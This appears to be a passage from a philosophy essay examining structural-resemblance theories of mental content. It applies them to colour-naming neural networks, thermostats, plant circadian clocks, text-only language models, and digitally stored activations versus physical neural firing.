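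We can use network K, from the earlier comparison of distances, to illustrate what an intervention might reveal. Its patterns lie at four corners, with red at (0.1, 0.1), orange at (0.4, 0.1), green at (0.4, 0.5) and blue at (0.1, 0.5). We assume that its output layer assigns each pattern to the nearest corner, so the boundaries between colours are the lines *h*₁ = 0.25 and *h*₂ = 0.3. We shift every orange pattern 0.5 to the right, which moves the orange prototype to (0.9, 0.1), without changing the output layer. The orange patterns are still on the same side of both boundaries and no nearer to either, so the network names every card as it did before. But red is now 0.8 from orange and 0.5 from green. If K's distances originally matched the relations among the colours perfectly, their correlation with those relations has fallen from 1 to 0.28. By Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's standard, the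 resemblance wasn't a cause of K's success at naming colours.

The same intervention on a trained network would need controls, because shifting the green patterns towards a boundary would cause more mistakes with unusual greens, whether or not the new distances matched the colours. If a shift carried patterns into another colour's region, we would also have to retrain the output layer. The left-right mirror image of K, for example, has exactly the same distances, but the old output layer would get every card wrong. A fair experiment would compare rearrangements that preserve the distances with rearrangements that scramble them, keep the clusters equally far from the boundaries, and retrain the output layer in the same way after both. If scrambling lowered accuracy on new or degraded cards and the other rearrangements didn't, O'Brien and Opie would have good evidence that the resemblance contributes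 to recognition. The success of Townsend's small face networks suggests that the resemblance wouldn't make much difference to naming.

Other tasks could give a different result. Suppose a later component receives the patterns for two cards and judges how alike the cards are by the distance between the patterns. Shea thinks people may judge the similarity of objects in roughly this way. With orange in its new position, the component would judge red to be more like green than like orange, and feedback would mark this as a mistake. Distances might also affect how quickly a network learns a new category. For example, if green and blue are neighbours, patterns for turquoise cards might already fall between them. So on Shea's view, two networks could have identical hidden layers, and the distances could represent similarity in one and nothing in the other.

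O'Brien and Opie's other vehicles, the fan-ins, do better on sensitivity, because a hidden unit's response depends directly on the relative strengths of its weights. In the example with three-number spectra, setting all three fan-ins to (3, 3, 3) would make the dark red, dark green and dark blue cards produce the same hidden pattern, so no output layer could distinguish them. But this only shows that the fan-ins must differ in some suitable way. Townsend's colour networks worked without clear templates, so their success doesn't seem to depend on the particular resemblance O'Brien and Opie described.

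### Whether use makes content or selects it

O'Brien and Opie's theory also refers to behaviour, through what O'Brien calls interpretation, which is a vehicle's effect on the system's dispositions. But they require the vehicle to make a difference, whereas Shea requires a relation between vehicles to make a difference. The pattern for a red card changes what K is disposed to do about the card, so it meets O'Brien's condition even though K never compares it with another pattern.

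In O'Brien's account of the thermostat, use determines which domain is represented, namely the air of one house, and the resemblance determines the content, including content the system has no use for. For Shea, use helps to constitute content, so an unused part of the resemblance adds no content. The two accounts therefore disagree about K after the change to its orange patterns. O'Brien and Opie can say that K misrepresents orange as less like red than green is, whereas Shea would say that K doesn't represent how alike the colours are.

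O'Brien and Opie rejected functional resemblance as circular, which gives them a reason to resist making content depend on use. Shea's account avoids that circularity because he requires the relation among the vehicles to exist independently of how the rest of the system reacts to it. The connections between place cells, for example, exist before the planner uses them. The match can therefore explain the rat's success, even if it counts as a representation only because the rat uses it.

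O'Brien's own argument also makes it hard to defend the claim that unused distances contribute to content, because it requires whatever gives a vehicle its content to explain the system's selective responses. The distance between the patterns for red and orange doesn't explain how K responds to red cards, so by that standard it shouldn't contribute to the content of the pattern for red. O'Brien and Opie could answer that many systems in the brain read the same patterns, and that some of these systems do compare them. That may well be right, and it would bring their theory close to Shea's in practice. But experiments on networks that only name colours can't support this claim about brains.

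### Language models confined to text

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies the requirement that a resemblance be used to language models that take in and produce only text, and are trained only on text and human feedback. In some of these models, the activation patterns for colour words are arranged rather like the colours themselves. Williams asks whether this resemblance could make the patterns represent colours, or whether the models represent only words.

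He begins with a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph, and a very clever octopus taps the cable. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replaces one of the speakers without the other noticing. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't know what "coconut" means, because it has never been able to connect the word with coconuts. Resemblance seems to avoid this problem, because two structures can match without any contact between them.

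Williams thinks this answer is too quick. Matches are so common that any given one may be a coincidence, or a by-product of another match. For example, people's use of colour words mirrors the colours to some extent, so a model that tracks how people use "turquoise" and "navy" will match the colours too. But the model's success might depend only on the match with word use.

He therefore asks two questions about any proposed match. The first is whether the model's processing is sensitive to the relations among its activation patterns. Experiments in which adding a single vector turns many different countries into their capitals suggest that some models are sensitive to some such relations, but Williams warns that they are weak evidence of sensitivity to others, such as distance. The second is whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match the ones among the things in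 question. A frog's brain might be sensitive to distances within it that happen to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's success wouldn't depend on that match.

A model's confinement to text is again a problem here, because if its only tasks are to turn some words into others, its success may never depend on anything except words. Williams replies that we can describe the same task in two ways. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write.

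Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to choose between the descriptions. On this account, a system's task is to bring about the outcomes that explain why it acquired or kept its dispositions. A frog snaps at small black things in the air, but it has this habit because such things were usually food, so its task is to catch food. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in existing text, and this training doesn't penalise a false continuation if it is what people would probably write. They then often train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. Williams argues that this second stage selects answers partly because they are true or helpful, so truth can become part of the model's task.

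The task determines what counts as success but not which match the model uses. A model with only the first stage of training might still represent real geography to predict text. For example, it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the right answer and departing from it. A model with both stages might rely on word statistics alone. Williams proposes to test which match a model uses by adjusting a layer's activation patterns to match either the real structure or the statistics of the text more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. The test is possible where the two differ, as they probably do for Australia, since people may well mention Australia alongside Sydney more often than alongside Canberra.

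In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues reported an experiment that came close to this. Pushing a model's activations away from those for a city's true location made the model worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that the models had only the first stage of training, so the experimenters should have measured success by which text was probable, not by what was true. They also hadn't tested the rival match with word statistics. He concludes that being confined to text doesn't in principle prevent a model from representing the world, but that further experiments must show whether any model does.

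Williams's appeal to human ratings is the weakest step in his argument. Raters reward what they believe, so raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw". Their beliefs are usually true, but probable text is often true too, and Williams doesn't count that in favour of the first stage of training, because the probability of the words drives that stage. By the same reasoning, the raters' approval drives the second stage. Training that checked answers against the facts, for example by running a program the model had written, would be a clearer case of a task that involves more than words.

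### A more favourable verdict

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more confident. They argue that language models satisfy all the conditions they take from several theories of representation, including the structural theory, for which they cite O'Brien and Opie. Their main evidence on structure comes from experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick on GPT-3, a text-only model. Patel and Pavlick gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with a few examples naming the direction in which the 1 lay. After examples of north and east alone, it could also name south and west. After examples pairing the names of reddish colours with the numbers that encode them on a screen, it could do the same for blues. Goldstein and Levinstein infer that the model already had an organised set of directions and colours, and that the examples only had to connect it with the grids and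 numbers.

These results are better evidence of use than a correlation between distances, because the model's answers about blue seem to depend on how it relates blue to red. But they don't show which relations among its activation patterns are responsible. Goldstein and Levinstein treat causal power as a separate condition, and support it with experiments in which changing a model's activations changes its output. A system can meet both conditions and still fail Shea's. K's patterns cause its answers, and they resembled the colours before we moved orange, but the resemblance had no effect on how well K named the colours. Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict therefore fits O'Brien and Opie's theory more easily than Shea's.

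Goldstein and Levinstein aren't much troubled by a model's confinement to text. Cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain runs from cats to the model's states. A sufficiently capable model might also form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, much as scientists do about things too small to see. Many models now take images too. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus, partly because nobody has said whether anything inside it mirrors the structure of what the islanders describe. They do accept that the structural theory is limited, because several different networks of physical properties can share the same structure, and structure alone doesn't determine which network a model's states refer to.

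## The objection that resemblance is too common to fix content

One pattern of relations can turn up in many places that have nothing else in common. So if content depends on matching relations, a set of vehicles seems to represent far too many things. O'Brien thinks this objection has done more than any other to make resemblance theories of content unpopular.

Suppose the strip in a thermostat has four evenly spaced bends at 10, 15, 20 and 25 degrees. The bends match those temperatures, but they match the heights of four evenly spaced shelves just as well, and the prices of train tickets costing 10, 15, 20 and 25 pounds. Maps have the same problem. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, point out that a map of Madison, Wisconsin, might also fit another city. The less detail a map shows, the more places it fits, perhaps including an amusement park or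 the floor plan of an office. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, adds that a map of New York's subway may have the same layout of connections as some group of neurons in someone's brain.

O'Brien and Opie's definition of second-order resemblance makes resemblance even more common if a relation can be any list of pairs. For example, three bends can be ordered from slightest to sharpest. If we write down the pairs (spoon, cloud), (spoon, bridge) and (cloud, bridge) and call this list a relation, the three bends match the spoon, the cloud and the bridge perfectly. A resemblance theorist has to exclude invented relations like this one and count only those that hold whether or not anyone lists them, such as "hotter than", but this restriction doesn't exclude the shelves and the tickets.

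Nirshberg and Shapiro take Robert Cummins to accept that a structure represents everything with the same structure, although Cummins also appeals to how a system uses the structure on a given occasion. They object that content could then explain nothing. If a thermostat's strip represents temperature, air pressure and many other things, we have no reason to say that it runs the furnace because it represents temperature. Ramsey, the critic of connectionist representations, held that the ability scientists want to explain determines what a structure represents. On this view, a rat's inner map represents its maze rather than some group of stars because scientists want to explain how the rat finds its way through the maze. Morgan replies that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until somebody studied rats.

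### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien answers with his three-part account of representation. The bends of the strip change what the thermostat does to the air in the room, but not what it does to shelves or tickets, so the thermostat's dispositions fix the temperature of that air as the represented domain. The match between bends and temperatures then determines which temperature each bend represents.

O'Brien uses the same account to answer three older objections from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. The first is that everything resembles itself, but few things represent themselves. The second is that resemblance runs in both directions, yet the Duke of Wellington doesn't represent his portrait. The third is that cars from one assembly line are very much alike, but none is a picture of the others. O'Brien agrees with Goodman that resemblance isn't enough for representation. He says that representation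 also needs an interpretation, and that this requirement accounts for all three cases. His answer works well for thermostats, because the strip changes how the thermostat behaves toward the air, while the air doesn't change how anything behaves toward the strip. It works less well for portraits, because someone who meets the Duke may well think of his portrait, and the Duke then both resembles the portrait and produces a thought about it.

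Dispositions may not always pick out a single domain. In a sealed room, warming the air also raises its pressure, so a thermostat that controls one controls the other. Nirshberg and Shapiro suggest that the bends of the thermostat's strip might mirror changes in pressure as well as in temperature. If they do, neither the resemblance nor the thermostat's dispositions determines which of the two the strip represents. O'Brien could reply that the thermostat's makers wanted to control temperature, but this reply would not extend to brains, which have no makers.

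### Ten ways to label five hues

If dispositions fix the domain, resemblance must determine which member of it each vehicle represents. Neither O'Brien nor Nirshberg and Shapiro discuss symmetrical domains, but we can test this step with the hue circle from Townsend's experiment.

His five hues form a regular pentagon in the order red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with neighbours 1.18 apart and all other pairs 1.90 apart. Suppose a network's average patterns for the five hues lie at the corners of an identical pentagon, labelled A to E. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to assign one hue to each corner, and the table gives four of them.

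| Assignment | A | B | C | D | E | Distances preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | red | yellow | green | blue | purple | all |
| Turned by one place | yellow | green | blue | purple | red | all |
| Reflected | red | purple | blue | green | yellow | all |
| Red and yellow swapped | yellow | red | green | blue | purple | some |

The last assignment fails because A and C are 1.90 apart, but yellow and green are only 1.18 apart. We can rotate the circle to five positions and either reflect it or not in each, so ten assignments preserve every distance. Resemblance excludes the other 110. But across those ten assignments, each corner gets each of the five hues twice. So even when we know that the domain is hue, resemblance doesn't determine whether the pattern at A represents red, yellow, green, blue or purple.

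A less regular network would have the same problem, because Townsend's correlation depends only on distances and so gives all ten assignments the same score. His five-hue networks averaged 0.89, and they would still have averaged 0.89 if he had labelled every red prototype yellow, every yellow one green, and so on round the circle. Adding more hues doesn't remove the tie, since ten equally spaced hues leave 20 assignments tied.

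For lightness, by contrast, only one assignment of patterns to cards preserves all the distances. Townsend's eight levels were 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the step at the dark end is half the size of the others. If the steps were all equal, we could reverse the scale, so that the darkest pattern represented the lightest cards, and every distance would stay the same.

This depends on an exact match, which no trained network has. The distances on the reversed scale correlate with those on the original at 0.98, because the two scales differ only in where the short step falls. Townsend's lightness networks had an average correlation of 0.95 with the original scale in the smaller set of cards. A network with that score could correlate with the reversed scale at anywhere from 0.87 to 0.99, so some networks might match the reversed scale better than the correct one.

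Richer domains usually have fewer symmetries. The strongest yellows are light and the strongest purples are dark, so a color space that includes lightness and saturation as well as hue is lopsided, and we can't rotate the hues without changing the distances between colors. O'Brien and Opie could rely on this, as Churchland did, but they would have to show that the spaces in brains and networks are lopsided enough to rule out the wrong assignments of content when the match is only approximate.

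The thermostat itself has a similar ambiguity. Suppose someone drops it, and when the room is at 20 degrees, the strip now has the bend it used to have at 17. Every difference between two bends still matches a difference between two temperatures. We can say that this bend still represents 17 degrees, so the thermostat is wrong, or that it now represents 20, so the thermostat is right. The relations among the bends fit both descriptions equally well, so we can't tell from resemblance whether the thermostat is wrong.

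### Whether dispositions can break the tie

A system's dispositions could fix individual contents as well as select a domain. If a network outputs "red" whenever a pattern falls near corner A, that disposition might fix A's content as red. But a network that labels all five hues has such a disposition for every corner, so its dispositions would fix all five contents and leave nothing for resemblance to determine. This account is very close to Shea's earlier view, on which a cluster gets its content from the output layer.

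Resemblance contributes more to fixing content when a system has fewer specialised responses. An animal might have five patterns at the corners of the pentagon, but only eat red fruit, spit out yellow fruit and leave all other fruit alone. If its behaviour fixes A as red, two assignments remain, the original and its reflection. If its behaviour also fixes B as yellow, only the original remains, so resemblance determines that C, D and E represent green, blue and purple. With ten hues, two contents fixed by behaviour would be enough for resemblance to determine the other eight, unless those two hues lay directly opposite each other on the circle, as red and blue-green do.

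This division of labour would be sensible, but it isn't quite what O'Brien proposed. He used dispositions to connect a whole set of vehicles with a domain, and here they also connect particular vehicles with particular hues. His account of interpretation may not allow the rest of the division either, because it requires a vehicle to change the animal's dispositions towards whatever it represents. If the pattern at C changes how the animal treats green things in particular, dispositions already connect C with green. If it doesn't, C seems to have no interpretation.

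O'Brien can reply that the pattern's object is the fruit, which it represents as green. The pattern at C then need only affect what the animal does with the fruit in front of it, just as each bend affects what the thermostat does to the air. In a real thermostat, many different bends have the same effect of leaving the furnace off, yet O'Brien wants each of them to represent a different temperature. His account therefore already needs resemblance to give different contents to states that cause the same behaviour.

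Mistakes are harder to explain. The owner of the dropped thermostat has set it to keep the room at 20 degrees, but the strip now reaches the contact at 23. Judging only by its dispositions, we could call it a good thermostat for keeping a room at 23 degrees. To say that it misrepresents the temperature, we have to appeal to what its owner wanted, what it did before the fall, or some standard of success.

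O'Brien and Opie can't simply appeal to success to fix content, because they criticise other philosophers for doing so. In *Intentionality lite or analog content?* (2015), they argue that if content is to explain an animal's success, that success can't also explain content. The example of the animal with five patterns suggests a way to limit the circularity. Suppose the animal's past success with red and yellow fruit fixes what A and B represent, and resemblance then determines that C represents green. If the animal later moves to a forest where green fruit is good to eat, the content of C could help explain how it copes, because that content didn't depend on dealing with green fruit. Patel and Pavlick's experiment, in which GPT-3 saw examples of only reddish colours and then named blues, looks like a success of this kind.

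### Maps and detectors

If content depends so heavily on use, resemblance may not have the special role that O'Brien and Opie give it. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue this by comparing structural representations with indicators, or detectors, which are states that reliably accompany a particular condition. Their example is a cell in a frog's visual system that fires when a fly passes. The cell may also fire at a small pellet, so we need a reason to say that it represents flies rather than flies or pellets. Dretske's reason was that natural selection connected the cell to the frog's tongue because the cell responded to flies. He was appealing to use, as O'Brien does when he explains why the strip represents temperature.

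Nirshberg and Shapiro also deny that resemblance gives us more reason than detection does to think that content influences behaviour. If we glue the strip in one position, its bend no longer follows the temperature, but it affects the furnace just as an unglued strip with the same bend would. A frog's cell makes the tongue flick whether a fly or an experimenter's electrode has excited it. In each case, the correspondence with the world affects whether the behaviour succeeds. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had appealed to success to show that resemblance matters causally, and Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that the same appeal works for detectors.

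Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that detectors are very simple structural representations. They imagine a scale with an odd spring that lengthens by 1 centimetre for each whole gram and doesn't move for anything in between. The order of its lengths matches the order of the weights, although it ignores small differences. A second spring lengthens only at every 2 grams, a third at every 4, and so on. The last spring lengthens once, at 100 kilograms, and so works as a switch. They see no point in the series at which the resemblance disappears. Morgan similarly says that a car's oil light measures something just as its fuel gauge does, but makes fewer distinctions.

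Counting the possible assignments shows how much resemblance narrows down content at different points in the series. A spring with eight equally spaced lengths has 40,320 possible assignments of lengths to eight equally spaced weights, and only two of them preserve all the distances. With three lengths, two out of six do. With two lengths, both possible assignments preserve the single distance, so resemblance doesn't rule out either and content has to be determined entirely by use. Nirshberg and Shapiro are right that no sharp line separates a map from a detector. But O'Brien and Opie need only claim that brains are nearer to the end of the series where resemblance rules out most assignments.

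Gładziejewski and Miłkowski had tried to separate resemblance from control more sharply with their rearranged thermostat, whose bends still controlled the furnace but no longer stood in the same relations as temperatures. Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that the resemblance may still be there for a system that interprets the bends in the right way. They describe a four-by-four sheet of brain cells in which the four central cells are on, forming a square. If we put the same sixteen cells in a single row, the square seems to vanish, but a process that treats each cell as if it were still in its old place in the grid can recover it.

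O'Brien and Opie have good reason to reject this example. Their theory requires the physical relations among the vehicles to match those in the domain, but in the row the reading process supplies the match. If a suitable key is enough for resemblance, almost any arrangement of cells resembles almost anything, and the original objection still applies in full.

### Clocks in plants

Morgan also objects that even if structural resemblance makes something a representation, it doesn't make it part of a mind. He uses a definition from the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, on which one system represents another when the relations in the first match relations in the second, causal connections between the two maintain the match, and the first guides an organism's behaviour towards the second.

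Plants have structures that meet all three conditions. Like animals, they have circadian clocks, chemical mechanisms that cycle about once every 24 hours and use daylight to stay in step with the day. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days without sunlight. Even in the dark, *Arabidopsis* plants use their clocks to prepare a chemical defence before insects start to feed.

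The days without light matter to Morgan's argument because many philosophers think the ability to use an inner stand-in for something absent distinguishes mental representation. People do this when they remember a holiday or plan a journey. The mallow's clock works as a stand-in for the absent sun, but Morgan doesn't think that a mallow remembers or plans anything. He concludes that structural resemblance doesn't explain what is distinctive about mental representation, even if we add that an organism can use the resemblance when the thing represented is absent.

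O'Brien and Opie can fairly easily accept that plants represent things, since O'Brien already thinks that a thermostat represents the temperature. Their theory is about content, and they earlier offered a separate theory of which contents are conscious. But then a structural resemblance in a neural network is not by itself evidence that the network has a mind.

The clock has the same symmetry as the hue circle. Its states follow one another in a cycle, and if they all shift by six hours, they match the hours of the day just as well. Gallistel's definition gives a straightforward way to choose between the two matches, because daylight keeps the clock in step with the sun. O'Brien holds that causal connections don't determine content, so he would have to rely on the plant's dispositions. One state might represent the end of the night because it turns the leaves towards the sunrise. But then,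 as with the dropped thermostat, it is hard to say what makes a late clock wrong.

### Intentionality without content

Most philosophers assume that intentionality, the way a mind is directed at things, always involves content. In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) take the more radical position that we should give up this assumption. On their view, an animal can pursue a fly or avoid a predator without any inner state that represents it. Natural selection and learning explain why the animal responds to some things and not to others. Content comes later, with social practices such as the use of language.

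*Evolving Enactivism*, a later book in the same tradition, gives one motive for this view. If content comes from social practices, creatures must take part in those practices to acquire it. Taking part requires cognition, which requires intentionality. If intentionality also required content, creatures would need content before they could acquire it. Intentionality without content avoids this circularity.

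O'Brien and Opie published their reply in the same year. In its opening part, *Behaviourism Redux*, they compare contentless intentionality with behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their history of stimuli and responses. They think behaviourism failed because the stimuli that reach an animal at any moment are too limited to account for the variety and precision of its behaviour, so the animal must have inner states that represent its surroundings. They add that natural selection can explain why there are animals that avoid traps cleverly, but not how any one of them does it.

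The failure of behaviourism shows that behaviour depends on complicated inner states, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because Hutto and Satne could accept it and still deny that the states have content. They could even accept that the animal survives because some of these states resemble its surroundings, much as a lock's pins match its key without representing it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo makes a more limited case for content in his own reply, *Being clear on content* (2015). He argues that Hutto and Satne leave no room for a kind of content that is central to cognitive science and needn't be involved in beliefs or desires.

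O'Brien and Opie agree with Hutto and Satne that basic forms of cognition do not have the kind of content that sentences have, which is true or false, although most philosophers have modelled mental content on it. O'Brien and Opie propose analog content as an alternative. For example, the brightness of an X-ray image varies with the density of bone and tissue, so the image represents density without stating anything. They suggest that creatures may acquire the ability to represent sentence-like content only late, and perhaps fully only when they have a language.

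O'Brien and Opie concede that resemblance doesn't produce highly determinate content. But they think analog content may be determinate enough for much of what brains do, since a doctor can diagnose cancer from a quick look at an X-ray. Where people need more exact content, language may provide it.

This is a good answer to the worry that analog content is vague, since a slightly blurred X-ray is still useful. It doesn't solve the problem of the hue circle, where the pattern at A could represent red or green even if the distances were exact. X-rays have this problem too, because reversing a chest X-ray preserves every distance between the ribs, the lungs and the heart. Doctors usually notice the reversal because most people's hearts lie towards the left. A few people have their hearts on the right, however, so radiographers mark the image with an L or R to distinguish such a patient from a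 reversed picture. A brain that represents by resemblance would need something to serve the same purpose as that letter, and in an animal without language, O'Brien and Opie can look for it only in what the animal is disposed to do.

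## Whether the resemblance must be physical, and which distances count

O'Brien and Opie say that distances in activation space stand for physical relations among patterns of neural firing. Neurons fire at measurable rates, but nearly all artificial networks, including the ones O'Brien and Opie trained, are stored as numbers in a digital computer's memory. The memory state that stores 0.88 need not have more of any physical quantity than the one that stores 0.27.

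One common format stores each number in 32 bits, each a tiny component in one of two states. One bit gives the sign, eight give a power of two, and 23 give the fraction that multiplies it. The table shows the codes for 1.0, the nearest smaller number the format allows, 2.0, and −1.0.

| Number | Sign | Power of two | Fraction | Bits that differ from 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 01111111 | 23 zeros | 0 |
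| 0.99999994 | 0 | 01111110 | 23 ones | 24 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 10000000 | 23 zeros | 8 |
| −1.0 | 1 | 01111111 | 23 zeros | 1 |

If a neuron's firing rate fell by less than a millionth, its physical state would hardly change. The same fall in a stored activation can flip 24 of its 32 bits, while doubling the activation may flip only eight. Two patterns that lie close together in activation space may therefore be physically very different in memory. We could recover the right order of distances by weighting each bit by its place in the code, but then we would be relying on the engineers' convention for reading the bits.

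### A circuit and a program

This problem also affects O'Brien and Opie's theory of consciousness, because it identifies experiences with activation patterns. If simulated patterns counted, a laptop running a small colour network would have experiences. *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie 1999) denies that they count. It describes a real activation pattern as an object with physically connected parts, such as neurons, each with a continuously variable property, such as a firing rate. A simulation contains only an array of symbols describing such an object. In their view, the array is no more an activation pattern than a simulated hurricane is a hurricane. They add that simulations run much more slowly than real networks, which they take as a sign that the array lacks the pattern's causal powers.

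Speed is weak evidence, since a faster computer could remove the difference in speed without turning the symbols into firing rates. The hurricane comparison is also less informative about content than about consciousness. A simulated hurricane can't flood a town, but a delivery robot can steer by a map stored as numbers. So an array could represent colours without being an activation pattern, though it might not do so by structural resemblance.

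O'Brien and Opie (2008), in *The role of representation in computation*, explain the difference with a block that bounces on a spring. If *x* is the block's distance from its resting position, then

*m* d²*x*/d*t*² + *c* d*x*/d*t* + *kx* = 0

where *m* is the block's mass, *c* measures the friction in the spring and *k* its stiffness. A digital computer can work out the motion in short steps of time Δ*t*, using the velocity *v*:

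*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *v*ₙΔ*t*

*v*ₙ₊₁ = *v*ₙ(1 − *c*Δ*t*/*m*) − *x*ₙ*k*Δ*t*/*m*

Suppose *m* and *k* are both 1, there is no friction, each step lasts 0.1, and we pull the block to *x* = 2 and let go. After one step *x* is still 2 and *v* is −0.2. After two steps *x* is 1.98 and *v* is −0.4, and after three *x* is 1.94.

An electric circuit can do the same job without arithmetic. If it has an inductor *L*, a resistor *R* and a capacitor *C*, its current *I* obeys the equation

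*L* d²*I*/d*t*² + *R* d*I*/d*t* + *I*/*C* = 0

which has the same form as the block's. With suitable parts, the current swings back and forth just as the block does. The circuit obeys its equation, whereas the computer calculates the values of the block's.

O'Brien and Opie say the circuit represents the block by structural resemblance, because relations among the currents match relations among the block's positions. The same property that gives a current its content also affects what the circuit does next. For example, if we add a component whose output is proportional to the current's rate of change, that output represents the block's velocity. By contrast, the content of the computer's symbols influences the calculation only indirectly, through people's choice of equations.

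A network of real neurons is like the circuit, and a simulated network is like the program. O'Brien and Opie could respond to this difference by excluding simulated networks from the theory, by giving them content through functional resemblance, or by treating the stored numbers as physical enough.

### Excluding simulated networks

Restricting the theory to physical networks fits O'Brien and Opie's view, stated in 1999, that connectionist models are idealised accounts of real neural networks. They sided with Terrence Sejnowski, who compared connectionist models with physicists' models of magnets, which replace the iron with a grid of interacting units. The connectionist Paul Smolensky, by contrast, had placed the models a level above real neural networks.

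On the idealised view, a simulation is evidence about the system it simulates. O'Brien and Opie could therefore use simulated networks to study connection weights without claiming that any structural resemblance exists in the computer, just as a meteorologist can use a computer model to study wind without claiming that there is wind in the computer.

A drawback of requiring the resemblance to be physical is that the theory wouldn't apply to most networks now in use. A language model on a digital chip doesn't simulate a physical network that exists elsewhere, so there is no other network that could have the resemblance. Content would also depend on hardware in a surprising way. Suppose an engineer copies a colour network onto a chip that holds each activity as a voltage. The copy would sort the cards just as well as the original, but only the copy would represent colours by structural resemblance.

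O'Brien and Opie could accept this, since they already say that digital and analog clocks represent the same time in different ways. But in their 2008 account of digital computers, they trace the role of content to a formal model that somebody devised. Programmers devised the equations for weighted sums and for training, but they didn't write down the relations among colours that a colour network learns. If those relations have content on a digital chip, it must come from something other than the programmers' formal model.

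### Functional resemblance on a chip

O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Functional resemblance and the internalization of rules*, ask whether the human visual system represents the geometry of motion or merely conforms to it, as planets conform to Newton's law of gravitation. Their test for representation is functional resemblance. A machine that adds integers passes this test, so on their view it represents the rules of addition even if those rules exist only in its wiring.

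A digital simulation of the solar system also meets this standard, because causal relations among some of the computer's states mirror the relations among the planets. By the same standard, a colour network on a digital chip could represent whatever relations its processing has come to mirror, although no programmer put them there.

However, O'Brien and Opie reject functional resemblance as a basis for mental content because they think it makes explanations of behaviour circular. It also gives content to only some of the distances between patterns. The distance between two patterns plays a causal role only if a later step compares them, so functional resemblance would give content to the distances that meet Shea's requirement that a resemblance be used, and to few others.

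### Counting the numbers as physical

A third possibility is that O'Brien and Opie could locate the resemblance at a level above the bits. The gaps between the numbers a chip can store don't rule this out. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues from historical examples that analog computers need not be continuous. O'Brien and Opie agree, and give the example of a clock whose minute hand jumps from mark to mark. The clock is still analog because the order of the hand's positions matches the order of the times.

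The obstacle is that no physical magnitude in memory grows with the stored number. Maley makes this point about a digital thermometer in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*. When the temperature rises from 14 to 15 degrees, one pattern of digits replaces another, and neither is greater. Many such displays even light fewer segments at 19 degrees than at 18.

The best argument for the abstract level is that we can predict what a network does from its stored numbers, but not from how many bits differ. Changing an activation from 1.0 to 0.99999994 flips 24 bits and normally has almost no effect on the output. Changing it to −1.0 flips only one bit but may have a large effect. A firing rate is also an abstraction, since it counts the spikes in some period and ignores their exact timing and the chemistry behind them. If O'Brien and Opie can ignore those details in a brain, perhaps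 they can ignore the bits in a chip.

Mallory works at this abstract level in *Formats of representation in large language models*. He treats directions in a language model's activation space as vehicles of content, although he describes them as geometric abstractions over stored values. He also gives the relations among activations a causal role. He argues that the model's attention heads, which calculate how strongly each word in a text should draw on the others, make these relations usable, whereas an older recurrent network compresses a text into a single vector and has no operation that compares one word's vector with another's.

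Unlike Maley, Mallory distinguishes analog from structural representation. He holds that a set of vehicles can have an analog format because its structure matches the world, but that it represents structurally only if the system's computations act on the relations among the vehicles. Adding dimensions to a vehicle doesn't produce structural representation if nothing in the system responds to them.

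If the resemblance holds at the abstract level, it is hard to say where the order among the codes comes from. Maley imagines a thermometer that shows 0 degrees with a column of 12 centimetres, 1 degree with 44 and 2 degrees with 5. We could invent a relation that ranks 12 before 44 and 44 before 5, and the order of the heights would then match the order of the temperatures. Maley denies that this would be analog representation, because the invented relation ignores which columns are taller.

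The codes in a chip look similarly scrambled, but nobody has to invent the relation that puts them in order, because the chip's circuits for adding, multiplying and comparing already respond to it. This is a good answer to Maley's example, but it makes the order depend on what the circuits do with the codes, whereas a rate of 88 spikes per second is higher than one of 77 no matter what receives the spikes. Resemblance at the abstract level therefore seems to be a kind of functional resemblance. It has one advantage over the kind O'Brien and Opie described: the chip's circuits could compare any two codes, even if the network's program never does.

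### Equal answers from unequal distances

Giving up the physical requirement also removes O'Brien and Opie's main way of saying which distances count. Many later networks use rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so multiplying the sum by 10 also multiplies the unit's activity by 10. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the next layer receives exactly what it did before, and the network's output stays the same for every input.

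Suppose two such units produce the patterns (0, 0) for red, (1, 0) for orange and (0, 2) for green. After we rescale the first unit, the pattern for orange becomes (10, 0) and the other two don't change.

| Pair | Original distance | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 1 | 10 |
| Red–green | 2 | 2 |
| Orange–green | 2.24 | 10.2 |

Red is nearer to orange in the original network but nearer to green in the rescaled copy. Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a correlation of −0.32 between the two networks. We can't explain this mismatch by a difference in how the networks handle colours, because they give identical outputs for every possible card.

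Because O'Brien and Opie require the resemblance to be physical, they can distinguish a network from its rescaled copy in a brain. The copy would have a neuron that fires ten times as fast and sends its signals through synapses a tenth as strong. An experimenter could measure the difference, so the two brains could differ in content even though they behave alike. In a chip, the choice between the two versions looks more like a choice of units, as if someone measured a town's north–south distances in miles and its east–west distances in kilometres, and then asked which two buildings were closest.

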